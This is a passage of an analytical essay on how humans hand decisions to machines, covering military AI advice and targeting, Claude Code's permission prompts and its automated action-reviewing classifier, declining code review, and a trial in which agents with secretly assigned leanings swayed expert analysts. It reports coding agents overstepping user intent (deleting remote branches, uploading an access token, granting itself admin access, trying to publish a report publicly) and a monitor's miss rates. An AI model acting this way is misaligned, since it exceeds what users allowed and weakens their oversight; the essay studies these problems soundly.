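The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow wrong advice from the AI. They had also done better in practice, so they probably had more correct answers to lose. If the practice scores carried over, wrong advice made the public abandon about 35% of their correct answers and the cadets about 11%. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested AI as for one still in testing, while the public changed theirs almost equally often for both.

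The last row is doubtful evidence of the strong algorithm aversion that Kahn and colleagues see in both groups, because their analysis seems to include rounds in which the cadet and the AI agreed from the start. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, and the AI advised them in about 44% of rounds, which gives about 519 rounds, almost exactly the 516 in the analysis. If the cadet and the AI already agreed, a cadet who rightly kept her answer would count as having rejected good advice.

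The experiment can't show that military training made the difference. The cadets were volunteers who were better at the task than the public, and they took the survey three years later, when AI was more familiar. No lives depended on their answers. Kahn and colleagues also note that an army's procedures may require staff to trust an AI more than its accuracy warrants, in which case the fault is the organisation's. The Army did roughly this with Patriot, and a more sceptical crew member would have had to go against training to hold fire.

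### What "appropriate" human judgement requires

The American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense revised on 25 January 2023. Kahn and colleagues still cited the revised version as national policy in May 2026. It requires designers to ensure that the people in charge of a weapon can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when it uses force. This clause neither requires a person to approve each shot nor sets a minimum time for a decision.

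Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revision for keeping this wording from the 2012 version without clarifying it. There is a reasonable case for a flexible standard, because requiring a person to approve every interceptor launch could be fatal during a mass attack, while only monitoring the system would be far too little for a planned air strike. But a flexible standard protects people only if someone decides what is appropriate for each weapon and tests whether crews can meet it. According to the Department of Defense's summary, a weapon must have performed reliably under realistic conditions and its users must take appropriate care. For Patriot, a realistic test would have included false tracks and measured how many the crew caught.

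An older American rule required "positive human control" of automated missile defences. Hawley found that it had little effect because officials considered it satisfied by not much more than "a warm body" at the controls. Patriot would probably have met the newer standard too, on paper, because operators could stop an engagement in either mode. That standard concerns what the design permits, so a system can meet it even when its crew lacks the time or knowledge to use the controls.

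The directive also excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", so software that only recommends targets seems to fall outside it, even if officers accept nearly every recommendation. The law of war still applies to the strike, but the exclusion resembles the defence the credit agency SCHUFA tried in court, that it merely supplied information and others made the decisions.

### Decision support in the war with Iran

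This gap matters more as armies use such software more widely. In the 2026 war with Iran, US Central Command reportedly relied heavily on the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources and helps staff identify targets. Kahn and colleagues, citing a Bloomberg report from March, write that information reached senior commanders in minutes rather than the hours or days it used to take. They consider such software a key reason the United States could attack thousands of Iranian targets in a short time. Before the war, an American unit using Maven had needed only 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

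These figures are evidence that targeting became faster and needed fewer people. Kahn and colleagues don't report how long commanders spent on each target in Iran, how many they rejected or how many strikes hit the wrong people. Commanders who receive information in minutes could use the hours they save to examine each target more closely or to approve more targets. The thousands of strikes suggest that they used much of that time to approve more. With 20 people doing the work of 2,000, there are also far fewer people who might notice a mistake before a target reaches a commander.

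## Coding agents: how approving each action became optional

Programmers who use coding agents, much like targeting officers, have had to approve one machine proposal after another, though a mistake is more likely to destroy files than to kill someone. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes one of the best-known agents, stopped making approval of each action the norm. It also published figures on how its users had behaved before the change, so this handover is easier to follow than most.

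### What a permission prompt asks

A coding agent is an AI model with tools for acting on a computer. A programmer types an instruction such as "fix the login page", and the agent reads files, edits code and runs commands until it finishes or needs an answer. One instruction to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sets off about ten actions on average and sometimes over 100, according to the company's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026).

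Some of those actions can do damage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's incident log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted code branches on a remote server, another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to alter a live database. Each agent was trying to do its job but went further than the user intended.

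As a safeguard, Claude Code originally asked the user for approval before every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. This is case approval, and the user should be good at it because she knows things the agent has to guess, such as whether "clean up old branches" meant the ones on her laptop or the ones her whole team uses.

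### How users stopped approving

Users could also write standing rules that approved certain commands automatically, or turn the prompts off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between one instruction and its next stop. Anthropic concludes that people were shifting from approving each action to watching and stepping in, which is a move from case approval to exception monitoring.

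That is plausible, but the interruptions are weak evidence that people were watching for danger. People interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. Because the software prompted for approval by default, some of the rise in automatic approval may only reflect people finding a setting they had wanted from the start.

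Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's staff went from intervening an average of 5.4 times per session to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This looks more like justified reliance than complacency, although a model judged which tasks had succeeded.

By the summer, many users had given the agent very broad permissions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports these figures:

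| Behaviour | Share |
|---|---|
| Permission prompts that users approved | 97% |
| Active command-line users who had written a standing rule for shell commands | 49.5% |
| Users who had turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% |
| Interactive sessions that started with prompts off | 25% |

Anthropic reports that 5% of users had a standing rule allowing any shell command, and 43% had one allowing any program in a language such as Python, which is almost as broad because a Python program can run shell commands itself. If these are shares of all users, nearly half had a rule this broad. If they are shares of only the users with standing rules, about a quarter of all users did. The proportion of users with standing rules was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

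As with the loan officer, the 97% approval rate doesn't show whether users read what they approved, since most of the commands were probably harmless.

### The automated reviewer

Anthropic had introduced its alternative, called auto mode, as an option in the first half of 2026. Actions that only read files go ahead without review, and so do edits inside the project folder, because the user can undo them later. A classifier, run as a separate call to an AI model, reviews nearly everything else before it happens. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation can't affect its decision.

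The review has two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no check that errs towards blocking, and the second reconsiders the actions the first blocked. In Anthropic's early tests, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents. Adding the second stage cut this to 0.4%, but raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% figure comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%.

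Accepting more missed dangers in return for fewer needless blocks is a value judgement, like deciding how many wrongly jailed defendants are as bad as one crime. Anthropic's engineers made that judgement for everyone who keeps the standard settings. Users can also set their own rules, but many will presumably never open the settings file.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

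On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans a week later. Large business customers had to opt in at first. Anyone can switch back, and an administrator can turn auto mode off for a whole organisation. Unlike the loan officer's case, this handover had a date, a published justification and a way to reverse it. But it came after many users had already stopped checking. Auto mode also suspends the broadest standing rules, so a user who had been letting every Python program run now had more of the agent's actions checked, though by a machine.

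Rival coding agents have made similar changes. Cursor reports that its classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats using the classifier are interrupted at least once.

### What 1,053 testers approved

Anthropic's main evidence is an experiment on 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the experimenters secretly replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run even if the tester approved it. The experimenters then gave the same commands to the classifier.

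The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier stopped 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often each stopped a command that the other had let through, and the rest of this table is calculated from those figures.

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier stopped it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

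The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed (second row), so using both checks would have raised the detection rate from the classifier's 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The drop is consistent with people no longer reading prompts when nearly all of them are harmless. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

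The headline result warrants caution for two reasons. Anthropic sells the product and has a commercial interest in agents that work for hours without stopping. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a database had been deleted. A programmer with her own code at stake might read more carefully, though she might also pay less attention after clicking through thousands of prompts over several months. She would still have to be more than six times as good as the testers to match the classifier.

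A more serious limitation is that the experiment used hired testers in an invented project, who lacked a real user's main advantage, which is knowing what she has agreed to. A tester can still spot a clearly dangerous command, but in most of the real misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger and wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

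The study is therefore strong evidence that a classifier beats people who click through prompts without reading them, but it provides little evidence about people who do read them. Anthropic accepted this distinction when it described auto mode as "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

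The experiment also did not test an obvious compromise, in which the classifier flags suspicious commands and the user decides only on those. The user would then see a few prompts a week instead of dozens a day. That might help, since the testers did best when they had seen few prompts, but even then they let five out of six dangerous commands through.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only data from customers who had agreed to share it. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleted records in a live database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

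This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and 63 in each did serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 automatic ones, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though both modes were equally safe. Auto mode was also still optional for most users, and those who chose it may have been more careful or given their agents different work.

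Another problem is that the grader and the classifier are both models. If they tend to overlook the same kinds of harm, the grader will undercount the harm that the classifier let through. If customers agreed, people could grade a random sample of sessions from both modes without knowing which mode each session came from. That would address most of these objections.

### Rejecting plans instead of commands

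Claude Code can also present a plan before it starts work. Users rejected 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of requests for single actions, so people who hardly looked at individual commands evidently still had opinions about what the agent should do.

The difference makes sense because a check should save more effort than it takes. A plan is written in ordinary language and may govern the next 50 actions, so it deserves more attention than a single command. The gap is too large to dismiss, although some of the rejections were probably requests for changes rather than signs of a bad plan, and people who ask for a plan may be unusually keen to review one.

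Anthropic studied about 400,000 coding-agent sessions from between October 2025 and April 2026, using a model to list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute each one to the user or the agent. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counted as finished, but only about 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work.

Users who knew more about a task often delegated more of it. In sessions where the user seemed to be an expert in the task, each instruction set off about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. Sessions with users of at least intermediate skill also ended in verified success about twice as often as sessions with novices. These users did not lose control of the work simply by leaving the details to the agent. But the study doesn't show whether they will keep their expertise after years of working this way.

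Approving plans also can't replace checking actions, because the worst mistakes may not be in the plan. In one of Anthropic's internal incidents, an agent failed to upload a report to a company drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. A person reviewing either plan would have had no reason to object. The classifier stopped both actions, so it held authority over steps that nobody had foreseen.

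Anthropic argues that regulators should not require people to approve every action, because this would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The argument suits its business, but the testers' results support it. People approved 86% of the dangerous commands, and those approvals would have satisfied a rule requiring human approval of each command. That doesn't mean a company should be free both to choose what replaces approval and to judge how well it works.

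### Reviewing code when output doubles

Programmers have traditionally had a later chance to catch an agent's mistakes. They submit finished work as a pull request, a set of proposed changes, and a colleague reviews it before it joins the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to this check at a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The study followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

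The company reached its target after ten months. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3. The number of active developers also grew, so total pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them rose 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share that automated systems reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

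There were roughly 310 pull requests by April 2026 for every 100 before the target. Applying these shares to that growth shows more clearly where the extra work went.

| Human review | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |

People were therefore commenting on more pull requests than before, but the number that nobody reviewed had grown about ninefold, and the number approved without comment had nearly tripled.

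Human review declined because there was too much to review, which fits the premise that workload pushes people out of decisions. The company partly chose this workload by setting a target for output but none for review. Greater trust in AI doesn't explain the decline well, because within the same month, a developer's AI-written pull requests were no less likely to get a human review than that developer's other work.

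He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written work with a bug fix than with a new feature. Neither measure would reveal a security hole that nobody had noticed, and fewer people were now reading the code where they might notice one. The study also covered only one company, which had unlimited budgets for AI tools and let developers choose how much to use them.

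Open-source projects show a similar decline. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests a quarter in public AI research projects. Human review generally fell as signs of automation increased. The review rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower than for others, but weighting the results by contributor eliminated the gap. A few prolific people who run many agents may account for much of the gap. The share of their pull requests that humans reviewed fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

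A survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no sign that using AI to review code removed human reviewers' difficulty in keeping up. Interviews suggested that reviewers may instead turn to AI because they are overloaded.

### What Google counts as human involvement

Google's figures at first seem to show that people there have kept much more control. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*, AI generates three-quarters of the company's new code, up from a quarter in October 2024, and human developers then review it. In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* found that some parts of its AI research were becoming automated but that "humans remain involved". Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer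 or contribute.

That figure is compatible with what happened at Anthropic. A Claude Code user who rewrites the agent's plan and then lets auto mode review its commands has steered the change without approving any of the actions. The 88% shows that Google's agents seldom worked entirely alone, but it doesn't measure how much people still decided, because correcting a design and typing a one-line request could both count as steering.

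The remaining 12% may be the more useful number to follow, because it presumably covers changes in which nobody did either. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. But they fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models, so a company that stopped steering them altogether would give up control of some work that they still do badly.

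## Data analysts: following the machine where no answer is correct

An analyst can test whether an agent's code works. She also has to decide what to measure, which cases to compare and whose results should count for more, and no test can show whether those decisions are right. An agent's good record at writing code is a reason to rely on its code, but not to defer to it on these decisions.

Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, report a randomised trial in which professional analysts mostly adopted those preferences anyway. The trial was published in October 2026 along with Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls*, which describes the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter.

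### A cooperative that hadn't defined productivity

The trial's 50 participants all worked with causal inference, the methods for estimating what effect something had. Each spent about an hour using Claude Code to analyse data from a fictional farming cooperative. About 40% of the cooperative's members had joined a voluntary, subsidised advisory service, and the board wanted to know whether to extend it to every farm or end it. The service had to raise productivity by about 3% to 4% to be worth keeping, but the board hadn't defined productivity.

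The analysts therefore had to make four choices before they could recommend anything. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces the options.

| Choice | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Crop yield per hectare | Crop yield per unit of operating cost |
| Comparison | How much enrolled farms changed, compared with the others (difference-in-differences) | Enrolled farms against the others directly, adjusting for known differences |
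| Farms covered | Enrolled farms only | All members |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Farms count in proportion to what they produce |

Any of these could move the estimate by several percentage points. Suppose nine small farms produce 10 tonnes each and one large farm produces 110, and the service raises output by 5% on the small farms and 1% on the large one. The average gain is 4.6% if every farm counts equally, so the service passes, but 2.8% if farms are weighted by production, so it fails. Both calculations are correct, and the choice between them depends less on statistics than on whether the cooperative exists to benefit its members or to increase its total harvest.

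Before the work began, a virtual coin flip decided which option the agent would favour on each choice, and a separate flip decided which recommendation. The agent had hidden instructions to make the strongest honest case for its side. It could not invent data or hide unfavourable results, and it could change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. None of the analysts suspected that anyone had assigned the agent its opinions.

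### Measuring deference with a coin

Studies of over-reliance usually count how often people accept wrong advice. That count is impossible here because both options are defensible, so an analyst who follows the agent has not made a mistake. The more careful method of Guo and colleagues cannot be used here either, because it requires a rule for scoring each decision.

Random assignment avoids the problem. The coin has nothing to do with the data or with what the analyst believes, so an agent without any influence would agree with her about half the time, whatever she preferred. Its influence is

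Pr(she chooses A | agent favours A) − Pr(she chooses A | agent favours B)

Herdağdelen and colleagues found that analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. If the coin that determined the agent's recommendation favoured each option equally often, analysts were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent recommended it than when it recommended the other (2 × 0.86 − 1 = 0.72). Assuming nobody chose an option just to defy the agent, the coin determined 72 of every 100 choices. The other 28 would have been the same whichever way the coin landed, and it matched 14 of them by chance.

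The same figure gives an estimate of γ, the share of disagreements in which a person gives way. Because the agent's choices were assigned at random, an analyst's own view would differ from them about 50 times in 100, and the researchers didn't need to record that view beforehand. Analysts departed from the agent only 14 times in 100, so they gave way in the other 36 disagreements, or 72%. By a similar calculation, bail judges gave way far less often. But "giving way" may be the wrong phrase for many of the analysts' choices, because some analysts probably had no view to give up.

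凤凰网's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese report on the trial, puts the 95% confidence interval for the 72 points at 60 to 83. It also gives agreement rates of 92% on the measure, 90% on the weighting, 82% on the comparison and 81% on which farms to cover. The analysts thus deferred slightly more on the measure and the weighting, which depend most on what the cooperative wants, than on statistical method, where their training should have helped most.

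In 38 of roughly 200 choices, analysts stated a preference before the agent stated its own. They switched in 60% of the cases where the agent disagreed and 6% of those where it agreed, which would fit 12 of 20 and 1 of 18. One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background and writing a detailed plan, but when the agent argued against two of the plan's choices, the analyst accepted its recommendation in a single line. These numbers are small, but they give little support to the hope that forming a view first is enough protection against simply following the agent. The results from physicians who judged heart sounds before seeing an AI's answer also gave little support.

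### How small choices settled the recommendation

The agent seemed to have less influence over the final recommendation. When it favoured extending the service, 54% of analysts recommended doing so, compared with 36% when the agent favoured ending the service. Herdağdelen and colleagues estimate the shift at 17 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). The agent's lean may also have led some analysts to recommend a policy that contradicted their own estimate, but that 23-point effect could easily be chance (p = 0.11).

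The analysts had not kept the decision that mattered, because the agent had already influenced the estimates behind their recommendations. An analyst whose estimate is 6% has little left to decide when the board's threshold is 3% to 4%. The coin flips for the four earlier choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. The 82% comes from an exploratory analysis of a small group and might well be lower in a second trial, but a strong connection is expected when each choice can move the estimate past the threshold.

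A change in method doesn't always change the conclusion. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) gave coding agents a biased prompt, which changed how they designed their analyses but hardly changed their verdicts. Support for the hypothesis rose from 2 to 5 of 20 runs for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for OpenAI's Codex, and both increases could be due to chance. An earlier study found a similar pattern among human researchers. Only eight of 72 teams found support for the hypothesis, and teams with anti-immigration views did so no more often than neutral ones.

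The cooperative's threshold may explain the difference. Its board would act on a gain of a few percentage points, so changing the measure could reverse the answer. In the other study, nearly half of Claude Code's plans and almost all of Codex's stated no rule for turning estimates into a verdict. An institution that adopts a precise threshold to make its decisions more objective may therefore give more power to whoever chooses the method.

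### Persuaded, or just going along

An analyst might follow the agent because its argument convinced her, or because agreeing was easier than arguing. In both cases the coin flip determined her choice, so her reason doesn't affect who held real authority, but it does affect the remedy. An analyst who was convinced after hearing only one side needs to hear the other, while one who agreed without considering the question needs time and a reason to consider it.

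*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with people, including professional canvassers and world championship debaters, over almost 19,000 conversations. The AI was reliably more persuasive, mainly because it could supply more information quickly. After coaching, the experts could match an AI limited to human speed and message length. An analyst with an hour for the whole job would struggle to answer an agent that can produce a page of reasons in seconds.

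The analysts also seem to have largely gone along with the agent. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that in 77% of choices, the agent took a side before the analyst had. In 39%, the analyst neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. The agent rarely explained why a competent person might choose the other option, and often the analyst didn't ask. KIberblick compares this to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure or proposal.

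A further experiment could separate the two explanations by having some agents state a preference without giving reasons. If analysts followed the bare preference nearly as often, persuasion would explain little. Researchers could also give the analysts a similar problem a month later, without the agent, and see whether they still made the same choices.

### What the analysts said afterwards

After the task, the analysts explained each choice in a questionnaire, but they could not reread their conversations with the agent. They remembered most of their choices accurately. In their explanations, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. About half (52%) rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

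Alex Imas of Google DeepMind, quoted by 凤凰网, calls this a classic case of subconscious manipulation, which is too strong because the agent argued openly and honestly. The 15% is also easy to over-interpret. The questionnaire asked why the analysts had chosen one option over the other, and they could answer fully without saying where they first heard the reason. Repeating the agent's argument doesn't prove that it changed their minds either, since analysts who had simply gone along with the agent would use the same argument to justify their choice. The 52% who claimed the recommendation as mainly their own are more direct evidence of misplaced ownership, but nearly half did not claim it.

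People can misjudge what influenced them even when no AI is involved. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and undergraduates property listings with manipulated prices. The prices swayed both groups equally. The students admitted this, but the agents largely denied it and credited their professional judgement.

Analysts' confidence was also a poor guide to whether they had followed the agent. They rated their confidence in their conclusions from 0 (no better than a coin flip) to 100 (they would stake their professional reputation on them). Those who had followed the agent on all four choices averaged 71, and those who had departed from it at least once averaged 73. An employer who asked analysts how much they relied on the agent, or how sure they were, would learn very little about whether the analysts or the agent had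 made the choices. Turner draws a similar conclusion about requiring people to disclose their use of AI.

### Fewer mistakes with the agent

The trial also gives an employer a strong reason to keep the agent. Another 11 analysts chose to work without it, and reviewers graded all the analyses without knowing who had used it. The reviewers found serious flaws in method or code in six of the 11 analyses done without the agent (55%) and three of the 50 done with it (6%). Analysts with the agent also finished sooner, in a median of 65 minutes compared with 90.

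Chance alone would produce a gap in flaws that large less than once in 1,000 times. But the researchers didn't assign people to work without the agent, so the two groups may have differed in skill or effort, and with only 11 people the true rate of flaws could be from about 23% to 83%. The comparison is consistent with a large benefit from the agent but doesn't establish its size. If the agent accounts for even half of the gap, a cooperative would be better off with a sound analysis that reflects the agent's leanings than with a broken one that reflects the analyst's.

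The trial shows that deference extends beyond tasks with a correct answer, but it doesn't establish that the analysts trusted the agent's opinions because they had seen it write good code. No group had an agent that was bad at coding, and analysts who trusted AI less were not reliably harder to influence, according to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), nor were those with more research experience or education. With 50 people, though, the trial could have missed moderate differences.

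### How far the result applies

No real farmer stood to lose an advisory service, and no analyst had to defend the report to a board. The analysts were also new to agriculture, and almost a third had at most two years' experience of data analysis. A specialist who had advised farms for ten years might know why yield per hectare would mislead this board, and would have more to lose from a mistake. But a real analyst facing several deadlines may have less time to argue than the participants did.

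The agent's instructions matter more. Ordinary agents aren't told to argue for one side, so they may push less hard. But they still favor some options. KIberblick reports that an agent that wasn't assigned a side chose the same five options in 91% of runs.

Herdağdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Registering a plan early stops researchers from choosing the best-looking analysis once they know the results. The delay would matter if the main finding were marginal, but it is hard to think of a reasonable analysis that would erase a 72-point effect. The team also reported the registered results that fell short of significance, which researchers selecting flattering results would have been tempted to leave out.

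### When many teams use the same model

A cooperative that gets one analysis may not mind whose preferences it reflects, as long as they are reasonable. The danger is greater when several teams use the same model to study the same question and readers treat their agreement as independent confirmation. 凤凰网 reports the researchers' warning that a shared model could create false consensus this way and make reviews of AI safety less independent.

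Suppose ten teams choose between two equally defensible methods, and without an agent each team is equally likely to pick either. The chance that at least nine pick the same method is about 2%, so a reader could reasonably take such agreement as evidence for that method. If all ten use agents that favor the same method and follow them 86% of the time, the chance rises to about 58%. A reviewer who checks each report for errors won't notice the agents' influence, because neither choice is an error.

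The researchers suggest that an agent could give the strongest argument for each option, or ask for the user's view before offering its own. They tested neither in the trial. Asking first seems likely to help less, because so many analysts dropped a view they had already stated.

An organisation could also use the coin flip to monitor itself. With its staff's agreement, it could randomise the agent's lean on choices where either option is acceptable and calculate how often the lean determines the outcome. Unlike planting errors for reviewers to find, this doesn't require giving staff bad advice. The organisation would need many decisions to get a precise figure, since even the trial's 200 or so left a range of 23 points.

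For a single report, the simplest protection may be to run every combination of the analytic choices instead of picking one. Turner wants to be able to explain, before signing an analysis, how its conclusions would change under the alternatives. Four choices with two options each give 16 combinations, and an agent that has written the code for one can run the rest with little extra work. If the service passes in 15 of the 16, the analyst's deference to the agent hardly matters. If it passes in eight, the board will have to decide what it means by productivity.

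## When supervision replaces direct decision-making

Bail judges kept most of their authority even where a score predicted better than they did, while data analysts mostly followed an agent on choices that had no right answer. Comparing all seven cases helps explain these odd results. The tables split flying and military targeting into two parts each, because authority moved differently between the parts.

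| Case | Was the machine better? | Time per decision | Volume | Did people have private information? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot and flight computer | Probably, at navigation | Continuous | Whole flight | Some |
| Collision alarm | Faster, not clearly more accurate | Seconds | Rare | Sometimes, a view of the other aircraft |
| Bail | In two cities, but not in Dane County | One hearing | About 600 cases per judge in one study | Yes, but few judges used it well |
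| Robodebt | No | None for many debts | 20,000 letters a week | Officers could get it from employers, then stopped |
| Breast screening (MASAI) | About as useful as a second reader | Not urgent | Hundreds of images a week per reader | Little |
| Patriot | Unknown | About a minute | 11 engagements in 30 days | Little |
| Lavender | Unknown | Allegedly 20 seconds | Allegedly up to 37,000 people | Raw intelligence, allegedly unchecked |
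| Coding agents | Yes, at stopping dangerous commands | Seconds | Dozens of prompts a day | Yes, what the user had agreed to |
| Data analysis | Probably at code; the choices had no right answer | About an hour for four choices | One report | Little |

| Case | Feedback on errors | Who answers for them | Did a rule change? | Role left to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot and flight computer | Flight recordings | The captain | No | Exception monitoring |
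| Collision alarm | Accident investigations | Disputed between crew and air traffic control | Yes, in 2003 | Carrying out the machine's order |
| Bail | Only on people released | The judge | In Kentucky, but judges kept the final say | Direct decision-making |
| Robodebt | Tribunal rulings, which officials did not act on | Recipients at first, later officials | The procedure did, the law did not | Rule-setting, with some case approval |
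| Breast screening (MASAI) | Within about two years | The radiologist | Yes, for the trial | Direct decision-making, usually by one reader |
| Patriot | Investigations | One officer, despite the Army's training | Yes, after the second shootdown | Exception monitoring |
| Lavender | Possibly none | Unclear | Allegedly, a general approval | Case approval |
| Coding agents | Often quick, except for hidden faults | The user bears much of the loss | Yes, a new default in August 2026 | Exception monitoring |
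| Data analysis | None | Nobody, in the trial | No | Direct decision-making on paper |

### Where the shift happens and where it is justified

The machine's accuracy is a poor guide to how much people still decide, as the rows for bail and Robodebt show. The number of decisions is a better guide. Robodebt's managers wanted far more decisions than their officers could make, and if the allegations are right, Israeli commanders did too. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, argue that a reviewer with no reasonable chance to verify anything isn't showing automation bias. They consider killings that followed checks this hurried a wrongful use of the program, which puts the fault with whoever set the pace.

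The analysts had an hour to make four choices, so the number of decisions doesn't explain their behavior. But they would never have found out that they had chosen badly, and most had not taken a position when the agent offered one. All these patterns are only suggestive, because cases usually become well known when something goes wrong or someone publishes data, so successes that drew little attention are missing.

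Four conditions justify the shift from making decisions to supervising them. The institution should be able to show that the machine does less harm than a person with a realistic amount of time would, both on average and in each main kind of case. It should not exclude people who have information the machine lacks and use it well. It needs to find out about mistakes soon enough to stop them. And an accountable person has to decide any question of values built into the program.

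The collision alarm comes close to meeting all of these conditions. Robodebt met none of the conditions, although it faced the volume and cost pressures that make a shift likely. Bail in the mid-Atlantic city was nearly the reverse, because giving the score a larger role was justified but didn't happen. So a shift in authority is very little evidence that the shift was justified.

### Whether the person still adds anything

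Many institutions keep a person in each decision because they assume that a person and an AI together decide better than either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested that assumption in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* by pooling 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They express each difference in performance as *g*, roughly the number of standard deviations between two average scores.

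| Human and AI together, compared with | Average difference (*g*) |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, where people were better | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, where the AI was better | −0.54 |

AI therefore helped people, but on average the stronger of the two did better alone. Results varied widely between experiments. Combining the two led to a loss on tasks with a fixed set of answers (−0.27) and a gain on tasks such as writing (+0.19), though the gain could easily be due to chance.

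Two of the experiments used the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time. People classifying pictures of birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. If each question had two possible answers and people's errors were independent of the AI's, people resolved about 86% of their disagreements with the AI correctly on birds, but only about 60% on reviews. Following the AI every time would have resolved about 69% of the review disagreements correctly.

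Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. Pride may also play a part. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* suggests that the person responsible for a decision feels a need to contribute, and that people underestimate how good automated systems are.

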